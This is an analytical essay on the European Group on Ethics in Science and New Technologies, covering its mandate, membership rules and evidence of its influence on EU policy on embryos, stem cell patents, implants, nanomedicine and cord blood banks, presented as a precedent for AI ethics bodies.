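# The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies as a precedent for AI ethics bodies

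## What the European Group on Ethics is and how it works

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is a small panel of experts that advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, on the ethics of science and technology policy. The President of the Commission appoints the members, who come mostly from universities and from fields such as law, philosophy, medicine and biology. The EGE replaced a group of biotechnology advisers in 1997 that had been set up in 1991. It has since also addressed doping in sport, solar geoengineering, the state of democracy and, in a 2018 statement, artificial intelligence. The group publishes full, numbered Opinions and shorter Statements, neither of which is binding.

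### From biotechnology to all of science

On 20 November 1991, the Commission, under Jacques Delors, set up a Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology to bring ethics into its decisions on research and technology policy. In 2001, the Commission's research information service, CORDIS, interviewed Noëlle Lenoir, the French lawyer who then led the EGE. The article, *A revitalised European Group on Ethics and new technologies eyes the future*, explains that at the time the group was created, new techniques were raising ethical dilemmas and a gap was opening between Europe and the United States. Lenoir said American researchers could carry on with their work so long as they had "sound science" behind them. In Europe, with its many cultures and political traditions, policymakers also had to consider social values such as the rights of the individual.

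Lenoir had an interest in presenting the group as necessary, but the advisers' early work fits her account. In *The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, Rafael Capurro (2002) lists ten Opinions from 1993 to 1997, on topics such as gene therapy, the labelling of modified food, prenatal diagnosis and cloning. Two dealt directly with EU measures then in preparation: a directive on biotechnology patents and a research funding programme.

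On 16 December 1997 the Commission replaced the advisers with the EGE and extended the remit to every field of science and technology. CORDIS's announcement, *Commission creates new Group for ethics, science and new technologies*, gave information technology as the main example of a field that biotechnologists alone could not cover, one that would also change people's everyday lives and needed ethical scrutiny. Lenoir later added internet privacy and novel foods. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, since seven of the twelve members had sat in the old group and CORDIS listed informatics beside only one name, the Austrian sociologist Ina Wagner.

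The subjects also widened slowly. The EGE's first ten Opinions, numbers 11 to 20 in Capurro's list, all concerned health or the human body, including those on doping in sport and electronic implants. *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, a 2024 set of slides by the group's chair, the political scientist Barbara Prainsack, shows that the range has since spread to energy, farming, surveillance, synthetic biology, the future of work, crisis management and the defence of democracy. By 2019 the group and its predecessor had delivered thirty Opinions over five mandates, according to the legal scholar Markus Frischhut (2021). The 2026 advice covers the green transition, the valuing of nature, the combination of neurotechnology with AI and, in November, AI in general, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

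### From a request to a published text

The group now operates under the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), which the Commission amended in July 2024. The decision replaced a 2016 mandate, which the Commission had issued as Decision 2016/827 and reissued within days as Decision 2016/835.

The Commission may consult the EGE on any matter within the group's remit, and the Commission's other expert bodies may consult it too. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, have no such right, but the Commission may draw the group's attention to issues they consider important. The EGE can also propose a subject itself, through its chair, but only if the responsible department, the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation, agrees. Under the 2001 remit, which Capurro reproduces, the EGE could take up a question on its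 own initiative without anyone's consent. Each request from the Commission now comes with parameters and a time limit.

The selection of members has become much more formal. In 2001 the Commission President still chose them informally, and the group included representatives of the Catholic and Protestant churches. Today the Commission publishes an open call. The 2021 *Call for applications for the selection of members* told candidates not to see themselves as representatives of a discipline or a worldview. It also required a declaration of interests, including employment, consultancy and research funding from the past five years and any investment of more than €10,000 in a company with a stake in the field. Officials first assess the applications, then a three-person Identification Committee examines the eligible candidates and sends a recommendation to the responsible commissioner. The commissioner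 proposes members to the President, who appoints them.

These steps protect the EGE from industry influence better than from the Commission's. The same commissioner picks the committee and receives its recommendation, and the members advise the President who appoints them. The limits on tenure give some protection. A term lasts at most three years, and nobody may serve more than three terms, so a member can stay for up to nine years. But the Commission decides each renewal. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2016/827* (2016), a term was two and a half years.

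In Lenoir's time, the EGE gathered evidence by holding public hearings, visiting laboratories and running round tables of up to 150 people, with guests including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. Under the 2001 remit, the group could order studies and invite experts itself, but under the 2021 decision the department does both.

The SAEGE project (support of the EGE by European academia and ethics bodies) now gathers much of the EGE's evidence. According to CORDIS's *Guiding EU policy through ethical insight*, it supplies literature reviews, expert consultations, workshops with interested parties and full evidence reports. It also scans for future problems, using tools such as web scraping and analysis of social media trends. The resulting watch list includes mirror life, which is the subject of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*. Mirror life would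 be organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells.

Under the grant terms in CORDIS's *Support for the Activities of the European Group on Ethics (EGE)*, SAEGE may offer options and conclusions but must leave policy recommendations to the EGE. The EU pays the full cost for up to four years. The Commission awarded the grant without a call for proposals, on the basis that only one beneficiary could do the work. That beneficiary has to both promote the EGE's work and assess its impact, and readers should keep this dual role in mind when they consider SAEGE's findings on the group's influence.

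The members write the texts themselves. Under the 2021 call, each must serve at least once as a rapporteur, researching and drafting an Opinion or Statement in English with co-rapporteurs. An Opinion must contain an overview of the science, a thorough ethical analysis and a set of recommendations. It must also promote ethical policymaking in accordance with the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (EU Charter), whose first article protects human dignity. The 2016 text used the looser wording "due regard" to the EU Charter. The group therefore starts from rights that already have the force of law in the EU rather than from a moral theory of its own choosing.

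Discussions are confidential unless a majority of members and the department agree to open them, although the secretariat publishes agendas and minutes. The group tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a simple majority of members decides, and anyone who voted against or abstained may attach a signed minority opinion. These opinions matter because a consensus text on a divisive subject can hide how much its signatories disagreed, while a signed dissent gives politicians a reasoned alternative. Dissent has become a little easier to leave out since 2021, when a right for dissenters to add their view replaced the group's obligation, under the 2016 text, to include any dissenting view in an Opinion that was not unanimous. When the Commission needs an answer sooner than an Opinion would allow, the EGE can issue a Statement and publish a fuller analysis later if necessary.

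The finished Opinion goes to the President of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and is published on the group's website immediately. The formal procedure ends once officials in the relevant departments learn of the recommendations.

### Advice without powers

The mandate does not allow the EGE to inspect laboratories or companies, grant or withhold licences, or veto proposals, and the Commission does not have to reply to its Opinions. Lenoir said in 2001 that the group "doesn't have power as such". She was generally satisfied with how the Commission had followed up the Opinions and thought it healthy that the two sometimes disagreed, though she would have liked more influence on food safety. A duty to reply would have left the Commission just as free to disagree, but without one, the public learns why officials set a recommendation aside only if those officials choose to explain.

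The group's legal basis is also modest, since it rests on a Commission decision that the Commission can change without a vote in Parliament, as it did in 2024. The mandate has been indefinite since 2021, though, while the previous one expired after five years.

The EGE advises the European Commission, while a research ethics committee examines individual projects, though people easily confuse the two. The European University Institute in Florence describes its own research ethics committee in *Ethics Committee*. A scholar there submits a particular study, typically because a funder requires it, and the committee can confirm to the funder that the study complies with ethical standards. Its answer bears directly on whether the study goes ahead. The EGE might advise the Commission on what rules should govern research with human embryos, but a scientist who wants to experiment on embryos has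 no reason to apply to it.

### The group since 2024

For most of its history the EGE's members were unpaid, with only travel and subsistence covered. An amendment of July 2024, published in Spanish as the European Commission's *Decisión (UE) 2024/1997 de la Comisión* (2024), introduced a fee of €450 for a full day. The Commission may ask members to work up to forty days a year and the chair and deputies up to sixty, which limits their annual fees to €18,000 and €27,000 respectively. These sums are too small to live on, but they make it easier for someone without a generous employer to serve. The amendment also set the number of regular meetings at four to six a year, down from a minimum of six, and allowed the group to meet online. It ended the rule that every Opinion must have its own public round table. The department must still organise round tables, but it can now choose the occasion,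 so an Opinion may reach the President without public debate.

The membership changed soon afterwards. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission President, reappointed Prainsack for three years, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics*. Others from the 2022 group also stayed on, including the bioethicist Nikola Biller-Andorno, whom the University of Zurich's 2026 notice *EGE Member Nikola Biller-Andorno contributes to Ethics Advisory Forum* still lists as a member. The panel had fifteen members in 2024 but has eleven in the announcement of its February 2026 Opinion, EU Reporter's *European Group on Ethics publishes Opinion on how a just green transition*. The mandate sets a maximum of fifteen and no minimum, so the Commission could make the cut without changing the rules. Four fewer members means fewer rapporteurs and a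 narrower range of disciplines, while the list of subjects is growing.

Staff work has expanded. In her 2024 slides, Prainsack described the group and its secretariat, a team of officials inside the research department, as the institution's two pillars. SAEGE has since become a third, and all three now operate together as the Ethics Advice Mechanism. According to the mechanism's *Contact us* page, the secretariat works out with colleagues exactly what a request calls for, SAEGE collects the knowledge, and the EGE weighs it and makes the recommendations. The members have far more help than Lenoir's colleagues had, but they also depend more on others to frame the question and supply the material they read. The officials who frame the question belong to the institution that will receive the advice.

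People disagree about whether this design is a good model for AI. Defenders say the panel is independent, yet close enough to the Commission for its advice to be written into law. Critics object that the Commission selects the experts and may ignore them, and that their ethical advice can replace decisions that elected politicians should make.

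## The case for the group: its advice on embryos, patents and nanomedicine

The group's defenders start from questions that science cannot answer. Geneticists can find out whether a test predicts a disease, but not whether an employer may demand the result or whether the person tested has a right not to know it. Noëlle Lenoir raised this right in an interview with the Brussels newspaper European Voice (1998), saying that progress of this kind "makes you think of new rights which did not exist before". She also expected costly techniques to create new inequalities, as unequal access to prenatal diagnosis already had. Her group could not remove these inequalities, but it could press lawmakers to consider every side of a question before they wrote laws that might affect several generations.

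Capurro, a member of the group in the early 2000s, sets a more modest standard. He holds that an ethics council exists to reflect rather than decide, and has no legal or moral authority. It should be politically independent and include a range of views, and it may seek consensus but should not insist on it. Its job, in his view, is to encourage ethical thinking in public life, not to make public policy "more moral". By this standard, a group can succeed even when the Commission ignores it, as long as public debate improves.

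Emmanuel Agius, a Maltese theologian who had belonged to the group since 2005, made the boldest claim for it in *Human Dignity in European Public Policy on Biotechnology* (2012). He argued that dignity already worked as a restraint in EU biotechnology policy, particularly through the group's influence. He was answering critics such as the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who thinks that talk of dignity adds nothing to respect for autonomy. He conceded that nobody can claim the Commission took its decisions because the group recommended them, only that the decisions are in line with the group's views. Agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, because the group and the Commission drew on the same treaties and heard the same public arguments. An official text that credits the group, or a rule containing something the group had proposed first, would be better evidence.

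### Money for embryo research

In 1998, while preparing its fifth research programme, the EU had to decide whether to fund research on human embryos. The group gave its advice on 23 November in Opinion 12, *Ethical aspects of research involving the use of human embryo* (McLaren, Martinho Da Silva and Schroten, 1998). As European Voice reported, the group advised that EU funding should not exclude embryo research in principle, but that the Commission should comply with national rules, such as the need for an ethics committee's approval, before funding it.

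The EU adopted the programme a month later. CORDIS's *Fifth framework programme will restrict funding for research involving cloning humans* describes two exclusions, one for genetic changes that children could inherit and one for cloning. Neither bans embryo research, so the outcome fits the group's advice. But the Council had fixed its position in March and the Parliament had held its second reading in June, months before the group reported, so on the main question the group endorsed a decision that was already likely. It could still have influenced the detailed ethical requirements, which the Council did not settle until January 1999.

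Opinion 15, of November 2000, dealt with embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and scientists usually obtain them by destroying an embryo a few days old. The group recognised the value of the research but urged caution, according to CORDIS's *Ethics committee urges caution on human stem cell research*. It wanted central public authorities to strictly control embryo research in countries that allowed it, and it wanted measures to stop a trade in embryos.

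In September 2002 the Council ruled out money from the sixth research programme for reproductive cloning, heritable genetic changes and the creation of embryos solely for research. The Commission then held back other funding for embryonic stem cell work, except on cells that laboratories had already isolated or banked, until the EU could agree detailed rules. In July 2003 the Commission proposed to pay for deriving new stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment. The group's own *Recommendations on the ethical review of hESC FP7 research projects* (2007) traces this proposal to the principles of Opinion 15. At the time, the Commission called the proposal "fully in line" with the group's opinions and singled out Opinion 15, in a text that Times Higher Education reprinted as *European Commission proposes strict ethical guidelines on EU funding*.

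This is good evidence of influence on the Commission, but the proposal failed. The Parliament supported it, but in December 2003 the Council could not reach the qualified majority it needed. Governments had shaped the earlier restrictions too. In the group's newsletter, *Ethically Speaking*, the head of the Austrian Bioethics Commission's secretariat recalled that Austria alone had voted against the sixth programme in June 2002, after its minister had demanded specific prohibitions. He attributed the funding bans and the pause to these disputes.

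When the Commission consulted the group on the seventh programme in November 2006, the Council had already agreed that the EU would not pay for any step that destroyed embryos, though it could pay for later work with the resulting cells. José Manuel Barroso, then Commission President, asked the group only how reviewers should check the ethics of individual projects. The members disagreed about whether embryo research was legitimate at all, but they took the political decision as their starting point and unanimously adopted Opinion 22 in June 2007.

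Agius sees this Opinion as a success for the principle of dignity, since members who opposed embryo research used it to win stricter conditions. Some of those conditions were not new. The group listed the use of leftover fertility embryos among its additions, but the agreed rules already required applicants to prove this, according to CORDIS's *Ethics group adopts opinion on human embryonic stem cell use*. Scientific reviewers in the sixth programme also already had to assess whether a project needed embryonic cells. The group did add that researchers should publish negative as well as positive results and make the most of any alternative that proved to have the same scientific potential.

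Barroso wanted the advice in time for the first project reviews, so reviewers could apply it directly, unlike the group's other opinions on embryos. It affected procedure, and applied to few projects. Of the 885 proposals that went through ethical review in the sixth programme, 18 involved embryonic stem cells. Agius also draws his evidence from the recommendations themselves. His case would be stronger with records of projects that reviewers changed or refused because of them.

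### Patents on stem cells

The group's position was stronger in patent law. The Commission first proposed a directive on biotechnology patents in 1988, mainly to help European companies keep pace with the United States and Japan. The Parliament rejected the proposal in 1995, largely over the patenting and genetic manipulation of parts of the human body, and the EU adopted Directive 98/44/EC in July 1998. Agius credits two early Opinions, from 1993 and 1996, with influencing the directive's terms, but he does not match clauses to specific recommendations.

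Article 7 of the directive gives the EGE the task of evaluating "all ethical aspects of biotechnology". With it, the Parliament and the Council wrote into legislation a body that the Commission had created on its own. The article gave the EGE no new powers but secured its responsibility for the ethics of biotechnology. When the Commission set up an expert group on biotechnology patents in 2012, it excluded ethical issues from that group's remit because they belonged to the EGE.

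Article 6 forbids patents on uses of human embryos "for industrial or commercial purposes". It does not define an embryo, and its drafters had not considered embryonic stem cells. In October 2000 Romano Prodi, Barroso's predecessor, asked the group about patents on inventions involving human stem cells. By then, inventors worldwide had filed more than 2,000 patent applications involving stem cells, about a quarter of them involving embryonic stem cells. One American foundation held a patent on both a method of isolating human embryonic stem cells and the five cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing) produced by that method.

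The group replied in May 2002 with Opinion 16, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Ethical Aspects of Patenting Inventions Involving Human Stem Cells* (2002). It considered a complete ban and rejected it, on the ground that a ban would slow research and harm patients. Instead it drew a line according to what scientists had done to the cells:

- Nobody should patent stem cells that scientists have isolated but not modified. They have no specific industrial use, and they are so close to the body or embryo they came from that a patent could amount to commercialising the human body.
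- Unmodified cell lines are hardly patentable either. They have a vast range of possible uses that the inventor has not described, so the patent would be too broad.
- Inventors may patent cell lines that they have altered, genetically or by laboratory treatment, to give them characteristics for a specific industrial use.
- Processes raise no special ethical obstacle, whatever the source of the cells, except that nobody should patent the creation of a human embryo by cloning to obtain stem cells.

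Much of this reasoning is ordinary patent law. The group appealed to dignity mainly to explain why unmodified cells and cloned embryos should not be patented, and it left room for a commercial market in everything else. BioWorld, a trade publication, reported that the EU's ethics advisers had come out strongly in favour of stem cell research.

The Austrian theologian Günter Virt, one of the eleven members who signed, dissented. He argued that nobody can obtain embryonic stem cells without destroying an embryo, so any patent on them involves using an embryo for industrial purposes, however much scientists later modify the cells. He added that the incentive of patents would draw researchers away from alternatives. Agius attributes the split to disagreement over which part of the directive should guide the reading of the embryo clause. The majority relied on a provision that allows patents on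 elements isolated from the human body, while Virt relied on the requirement that an invention have an industrial application, which in his view made every such patent commercial by definition. Lenoir said the disagreement showed "limitations to harmonisation", according to Times Higher Education's *EGE presents stem cell opinion to Romano Prodi* (2002).

Oliver Brüstle, a German researcher, had patented a method for turning human embryonic stem cells into nerve cells. Greenpeace challenged the patent, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what the directive meant by "human embryo" and "industrial or commercial purposes". On 18 October 2011 the Court ruled that a human egg is an embryo from fertilisation, and that inventors cannot patent an invention that requires the prior destruction of embryos. Its definition also covered cloned embryos and unfertilised eggs that scientists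 had stimulated to divide, but in 2014 the Court exempted stimulated eggs that have no inherent capacity to develop into a human being.

The judgment went against the majority of the group. Brüstle had turned embryonic stem cells into a specific type of cell, which is the kind of invention Opinion 16 accepted. Lenoir's example of patentable material had been stem cells that a specific technique had turned into muscle tissue. The Court instead considered how researchers had obtained the stem cells. The Parliament had taken a similar view in a 2005 resolution, as had the European Patent Office in 2008, when it refused the American foundation's application for a method of deriving stem cells from embryos. The group and the Court agreed, however, that nobody should patent the cloning of human embryos.

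Agius welcomes the judgment as a vindication of dignity and of Virt. But it is awkward evidence for the group's influence, because it matched Virt's position, which ten other members did not share. The resemblance also does not show that the judges relied on Virt, since they were interpreting the same directive and could have reached his conclusion from its text. The episode better supports Capurro's more modest case. The group had published Virt's minority argument in full, so anyone who consulted the Opinion in the following nine years could weigh both readings.

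A less prominent recommendation is more likely to have changed something. Opinion 16 called for a public EU register of unmodified stem cell lines, so that researchers could find existing lines instead of deriving them again. By 2007 a European registry of embryonic lines existed, and the group was advising EU-funded projects to use the cells banked there. The group's influence is plausible because its proposal was specific and came before the registry, but it is not proven, since others may have called for one too.

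### Implants and nanomedicine

In March 2005 the group moved further into digital technology, on its own initiative, with Opinion 20, *Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body*. The rapporteurs were Capurro, a specialist in information ethics, and Stefano Rodotà, a jurist who had chaired Italy's data protection authority. The opinion covers electronic devices from pacemakers to the VeriChip, an identity chip the size of a grain of rice that customers of a beach club in Spain and the Netherlands were already using to pay for drinks.

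The group argued that a person's consent is necessary but cannot justify every implant. It cited a 2004 case in which the EU Court let German authorities ban a game of simulated killing as an affront to dignity, even though the players had consented. It also required the intrusion to be proportionate to the purpose, which would make a chip that merely speeds up entry to a building unlawful. A medical implant had to serve an important aim such as saving life or restoring health, be necessary for that aim, and have no alternative that was both less invasive and cheaper. Doctors had to tell patients about the risk of tracking and of unauthorised access to their data, and be open about risks that were hard to predict.

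The group advised that implants should enhance people's abilities only to bring them into the normal range for the population or to improve their health prospects, for example by making the immune system resistant to HIV. It wanted to ban implants that change a person's identity or memory, or that help some people dominate others. The members admitted that the border between repair and enhancement is not strict and that "normal" is imprecise. Cochlear implants gave them a difficult case. The implants can give deaf children some hearing, but promoting them also promotes one view of what is normal, and many deaf people who sign do not think they need repair.

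The strictest conditions applied to surveillance. A legislature would have to find an urgent need that no less intrusive method could meet, and an independent court would have to approve and monitor each case. Even then the group did not favour such uses. It asked the Commission to start work on legislation and expected to review its advice within three to five years. Agius quotes the Opinion's definition of dignity but names no law that resulted from the Opinion, and his two examples of the group's influence are patents and stem cell funding. The Opinion is better evidence that a standing group can start early, because the members discussed people permanently connected to networks, and who would control those networks, while they still considered the field to be in its infancy.

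The nanomedicine Opinion came about in a more usual way. Nanomedicine uses materials and devices built at the scale of molecules, for example to deliver drugs or detect disease. In its 2005 action plan for nanotechnology, the Commission announced that it would ask the group for an ethical analysis of nanomedicine, partly so that reviewers could assess future research projects properly. According to a memo from the European Commission (2007), Barroso made the request in November 2005 and received Opinion 21 in January 2007.

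The group put safety first, according to CORDIS's *Ethics group publishes opinion on nanomedicine*. It wanted uncertain risks investigated before they caused harm. It recommended assessing nanomedicine's likely social effects in advance, including those in developing countries, and setting up a European network on nanotechnology ethics. It also wanted research ethics committees in different countries to exchange information about toxicity studies and about how they obtained informed consent where safety was in question. It proposed no new regulatory structures for nanomedicine at that stage, according to a summary by the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk (2007).

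The EU was already committed to nanotechnology. It had put more than €1.36 billion into the field under the sixth research programme and planned about €3.5 billion under the seventh, according to the Publications Office of the European Union's *Opinion on the ethical aspects of nanomedicine* (2007). The group's advice to continue, with better safety research and the existing regulators, suited those plans. The advice may have been sound, but it is poor evidence of influence because the Commission had little to change.

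### How the group argues

The Opinions on stem cell patents and implants both argue from dignity and the EU Charter. When the group wrote them, the Charter was a solemn declaration that became binding only with the Lisbon Treaty in 2009. The members were therefore applying these rights to new technologies before the law required it, which their defenders say is the purpose of a standing group. But dignity did not settle the hardest question, since Virt and his colleagues all accepted it and still reached opposite conclusions about embryos. Opinion 20 concedes that people invoke dignity both to protect an individual's choices and to control individuals in the name of someone else's values, an ambiguity that gives some support to Macklin's complaint.

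The group treats precaution as a procedure. In the implants Opinion, it requires decision-makers to keep checking a technology's effects, to accept that zero risk is impossible and to match restrictions to the possible harm. This can lead to a ban, or to approval once the risk has fallen. The nanomedicine advice follows the same pattern and calls for more study but not for a new regulator.

Fair access, which concerned Lenoir in 1998, led to some of the group's most practical recommendations. In Opinion 16 the group encouraged compulsory licences where a patent holder abuses its rights and blocks diagnosis or treatment. These licences let others use an invention without the owner's agreement. In Opinion 20 the group wanted patients to receive medical implants according to need rather than wealth or social position. Member states would have to act on both recommendations, since they issue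 compulsory licences and run the health services.

The group also called for public debate on cloning, implants, nanomedicine and embryonic stem cells. In 2001 it held a round table on stem cell patents with members of the European Parliament, patients, companies and religious representatives, but a wider debate depended on others. Opinion 20 gave that task to the member states and their national ethics councils, while Opinion 16 called the debate on cloning urgent without saying who should organise it.

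## The case against: ethics experts in place of political decisions

The group's critics are mostly lawyers and social scientists who study how the EU governs biotechnology. They object that the EU gave moral questions to appointed experts at all, that the Commission has too much control over those experts, and that the advice may change little. Few of them dispute a particular Opinion.

### Speaking for Europe

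The EU treaties allow the EU to build a common market and, within limits, to protect public health, but not to bring national moral rules into line with each other. The legal scholars Marcella Favale and Aurora Plomer base this argument on the treaties' requirements that the EU respect national identities and act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. Yet moral rules enter EU law indirectly, they write in *Fundamental Disjunctions in the EU Legal Order on Human Tissue, Cells* (2009), through human rights texts, the judgments of the EU Court and the EGE's Opinions.

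Member states disagree deeply about what those rules should be. The 2004 directive on human tissues and cells was meant to set safety standards, but it attracted more than 120 amendments, many aimed at excluding embryonic cells. Countries also differ on what counts as informed consent and on whether donors may forbid particular uses of their tissue. Favale and Plomer also see a problem with the idea of a European ethic. Moral principles are normally meant to apply to everyone, so a specifically European set could be criticized as regionally biased.

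Favale and Plomer consider norms such as dignity so open-ended that agreement on the words settles little, and the group's split over stem cell patents supports them. This weakens one possible defence of the group, that it works from the EU Charter, which is now binding law.

In *EU ban on hESC Patents*, a talk at Oxford, Plomer made a similar complaint about the EU Court's ruling on human embryonic stem cell patents. She thought the ruling disregarded the diversity of Europe's moral and legal cultures. The comparison helps the group, because the Court imposed one answer on every member state, while the group's Opinion on the same question left them as free as before. *Mapping the role of official bioethics advice in the governance of biotechnologies* (Mohr, Busby and colleagues, 2012) quotes a 2008 article in which Plomer suggested that the group could be useful as "a deliberative chamber",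 a place to argue about ethical questions.

Mariachiara Tallacchini, an Italian legal philosopher, is more concerned about citizens than about national differences. Her *From commitment to committees* (2009) begins with an April 1991 Commission paper on making European biotechnology competitive. The Commission considered having regulators assess whether a new product would benefit society, as well as its safety, effectiveness and quality, but rejected the idea because uncertainty might drive investment away. It also wanted to separate ethical questions about human life from animal welfare, the environment and economic effects, because it thought a combined debate would be ineffectual. Seven months later it set up the first group of advisers. In Tallacchini's reading, a political argument about whether Europeans wanted the technology had become a narrower question for experts.

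Tallacchini calls the result a soft legal tool, but it can have strong effects. Many directives now mention ethics advice as a formal step, and a law that has passed this step appears to have society's approval. Leaving ethics to the member states would answer Favale and Plomer's treaty argument but not Tallacchini's objection, because citizens who disagree with their own government would still go unheard. In a debate she cites on a 2007 regulation on advanced therapies, a member of the European Parliament ruled out elected representatives' own moral judgement by saying the text had no room for "personal ethical views".

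*The “Ethification” of Artificial Intelligence* (Casiraghi, 2024) extends this criticism to AI. Simone Casiraghi uses “ethification” to describe the spread of ethics through EU policy, legislation and industry initiatives. He places this spread in the context of the biotechnology advisers of the 1990s.

The best reply comes from Capurro (2010), whose *Ethics and Public Policy in Europe* argues that an ethics committee should not predetermine or replace a parliament's decisions, and cannot stand in for debate in the media or at public meetings. He calls committees "instruments for public awareness", and on that view the group need not speak for Europe or even agree. The Parliament also continued to decide for itself, rejecting the first patent directive more than three years after the advisers started work. But Capurro is describing how a committee ought to work, and Tallacchini's criticism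 concerns how officials use one. Her 1991 paper is good evidence of the Commission's motives for creating the group, but weaker evidence of what the members did later.

### The Commission and its advisers

The Commission appoints the members, frames most of the questions and supplies the secretariat. The appointments have caused open disputes. In October 2005 Barroso announced nine new members for the panel of fifteen. Bosch's *Concerns over new EU ethics panel* reported complaints that politics and religion had counted for more than ability or experience, and scientists feared that a more conservative panel would seek new limits on research. The new panel's first two Opinions, on nanomedicine and embryonic stem cells, did not call for a halt to either.

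Annabelle Littoz-Monnet, a political scientist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, sees the opposite danger, that the group helps the Commission to push research forward. She argues that ethics advice can defuse a dispute by turning a clash of values into a matter of expert reasoning, and by letting officials say they have listened widely when they have not involved the public.

Littoz-Monnet's main case study is nanotechnology. In *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance* (2021), she reconstructs it from the Commission's policy papers, a paper by the industry's nanomedicine platform and the text of Opinion 21. Between December 2014 and June 2016, she also interviewed officials in the Commission's research and health departments, an adviser in the President's policy office and a board member of the industry platform.

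The Commission wanted to catch up with a large American nanotechnology research programme launched in 2000, and in 2004 it said it would rely on existing regulation as far as possible. That year, Britain's Royal Society concluded that regulators should treat nanoparticles as new substances, and Green politicians and environmental groups called for moratoriums. Officials remembered how protests and national refusals had blocked genetically modified food in the 1990s. One told Littoz-Monnet that the Commission had hired him to prevent a repeat. In this setting, Barroso asked for an Opinion on nanomedicine. The President's adviser said they had acted early on public concerns, "not to counter them, but to pre-empt and incorporate them".

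Opinion 21 left safety to risk assessors and proposed that a network of specialists continue the ethical discussion. In 2008 the Commission concluded that existing law largely covered the risks, and said separately that ethical issues should be handled as the group had indicated. Littoz-Monnet argues that separating safety from ethics returned the campaigners' main worry, the safety of the materials, to technical bodies. Companies later sold nanomaterials in toothpaste, sun cream and children's sweets.

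According to Preston (2014), in *Bioethical Expertise and Government*, Littoz-Monnet had earlier used news articles, reports and interviews to study the dispute over embryo research. She found that the Commission turned to the group when the debate reached a stalemate. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes her view that the group's advice moved the debate from irreconcilable positions to technicalities. Barroso's narrow question for Opinion 22 fits that description, but governments had already decided on the funding, so the experts did not take that decision from them.

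The interviews are strong evidence of motive, because officials rarely admit to trying to prevent a controversy, but weaker evidence that the Opinion had this effect. They took place about ten years after Barroso's request, and Littoz-Monnet quotes no campaigner who gave up because of the Opinion. She calls the opposition moderate, so it might have faded anyway. The group's members may also have sincerely concluded that better testing under existing law was enough.

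The Graduate Institute's presentation of her book on bioethics and expertise describes "calibration", in which experts restrain themselves so that their advice suits the policy debate. No one has to order them to do this. Calibration is plausible but hard to test, because an Opinion that agrees with the Commission looks the same whether the group's members held back or were persuaded. Successive drafts might show which happened, but the group keeps its internal papers closed, even to the rest of the Commission.

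In the group's defence, it has given advice that nobody requested, such as the implants Opinion, and it published Virt's dissent on patents, though Littoz-Monnet regards such dissents as exceptions. The point about unrequested advice is weaker now, because the group needs the research department's consent to choose a subject, and Littoz-Monnet says that department led the push for nanotechnology.

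### The Opinion on cord blood banks

The best way to test the claim that the group's advice has little effect is to trace what happened after a single Opinion. Alison Mohr, Helen Busby, Tamara Hervey and Robert Dingwall did this for Opinion 19, on commercial banks for umbilical cord blood.

Umbilical cord blood contains stem cells that doctors can transplant to treat blood disorders. Public banks collect donations for any patient who matches, while private banks charge parents to store the blood for their own child, who is very unlikely to need it. When the American company Cryo-Cell brought private storage to Europe in 2000, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, Ria Oomen-Ruijten, complained that its advertising played on parents' fears of illness and death. The Commission was reluctant to interfere with a business that member states allowed, but in August 2001 it asked the group for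 an Opinion.

The group commissioned a worldwide study of the banks and held closed hearings with doctors, tissue bankers and Commission departments. Its Opinion of March 2004 questioned the legitimacy of the commercial banks because they sold a service that had no real use in treatment at the time. The members worried that paid storage would undermine a system built on donation and solidarity. If the stored cells later proved useful, only families who could afford storage would benefit.

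Some members wanted a ban. The majority thought a ban would unduly restrict free enterprise and parents' choice, so the group advised member states to:

- discourage commercial banks, and license and supervise them where they were legal;
- control their advertising, so that parents received accurate information;
- give more support to public banks and to the networks that match donations with patients.

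The group also called for a European debate on the growing role of the market in health care. Mohr and colleagues thought the group had recognised the threat from commercial banks but had not confronted it, and had resorted to calling for better information and public debate.

The researchers traced the Opinion's reception by searching EU legislative databases and reading legislative proposals, parliamentary proceedings and the publications of national ethics committees. In 2007 they also held eight interviews with past and present members who had worked on the Opinion and with past and present heads of the secretariat. The head of the secretariat managed their access to serving members, and they could not observe the group's meetings.

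The researchers found no mention of Opinion 19 in the EU's legislative databases, and no sign that anyone had used it to interpret binding law. The obvious place for its advice was the directive on tissues and cells, which covers cord blood banks, but the EU adopted that directive on 31 March 2004, fifteen days after the Opinion appeared. One member of the group blamed the two and a half years it had taken over the Opinion. The researchers add that the subject may have been too narrow for a general law.

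Opinion 11, on tissue banking, had much more influence on the same directive. The group issued it in 1998, and the Commission stated that its proposal for the directive reflected the Opinion's recommendations. The directive's preamble includes principles of voluntary and unpaid donation that the Opinion had set out. This is some of the clearest evidence that the group has influenced legislation, and the advice was broad and came before the Commission had written its proposal.

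Opinion 19 had more success with national and professional bodies. It informed advice by the Austrian Bioethics Commission and the Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics. In Britain, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists and the Royal College of Midwives cited it. Personal connections helped. Virt, who had co-written the Opinion, spoke about it to the Austrian health ministry, and the group's president, Göran Hermerén, also sat on the Swedish council.

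One member said the Opinion had also played a part in his country's decision to set up a public bank, and others thought private banks had become more careful in their advertising. The citations are firmer evidence, because these claims come from people who helped to produce the Opinion. But the citations show only that other advisers read the text, and not that any bank changed its behaviour. France and Spain prohibited or restricted commercial banking, but the study does not attribute either decision to the group.

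Mohr and colleagues judged the group by the Commission's own standards for expert advice, which are quality, openness and effectiveness. They accepted that the group had influenced policies and positions on cord blood. But it had heard only from experts, in private, and its members represented only themselves, so Mohr and colleagues asked to whom those members were accountable. They concluded that the group had "largely failed" to contribute to the democratic legitimacy of EU decisions on contested technologies.

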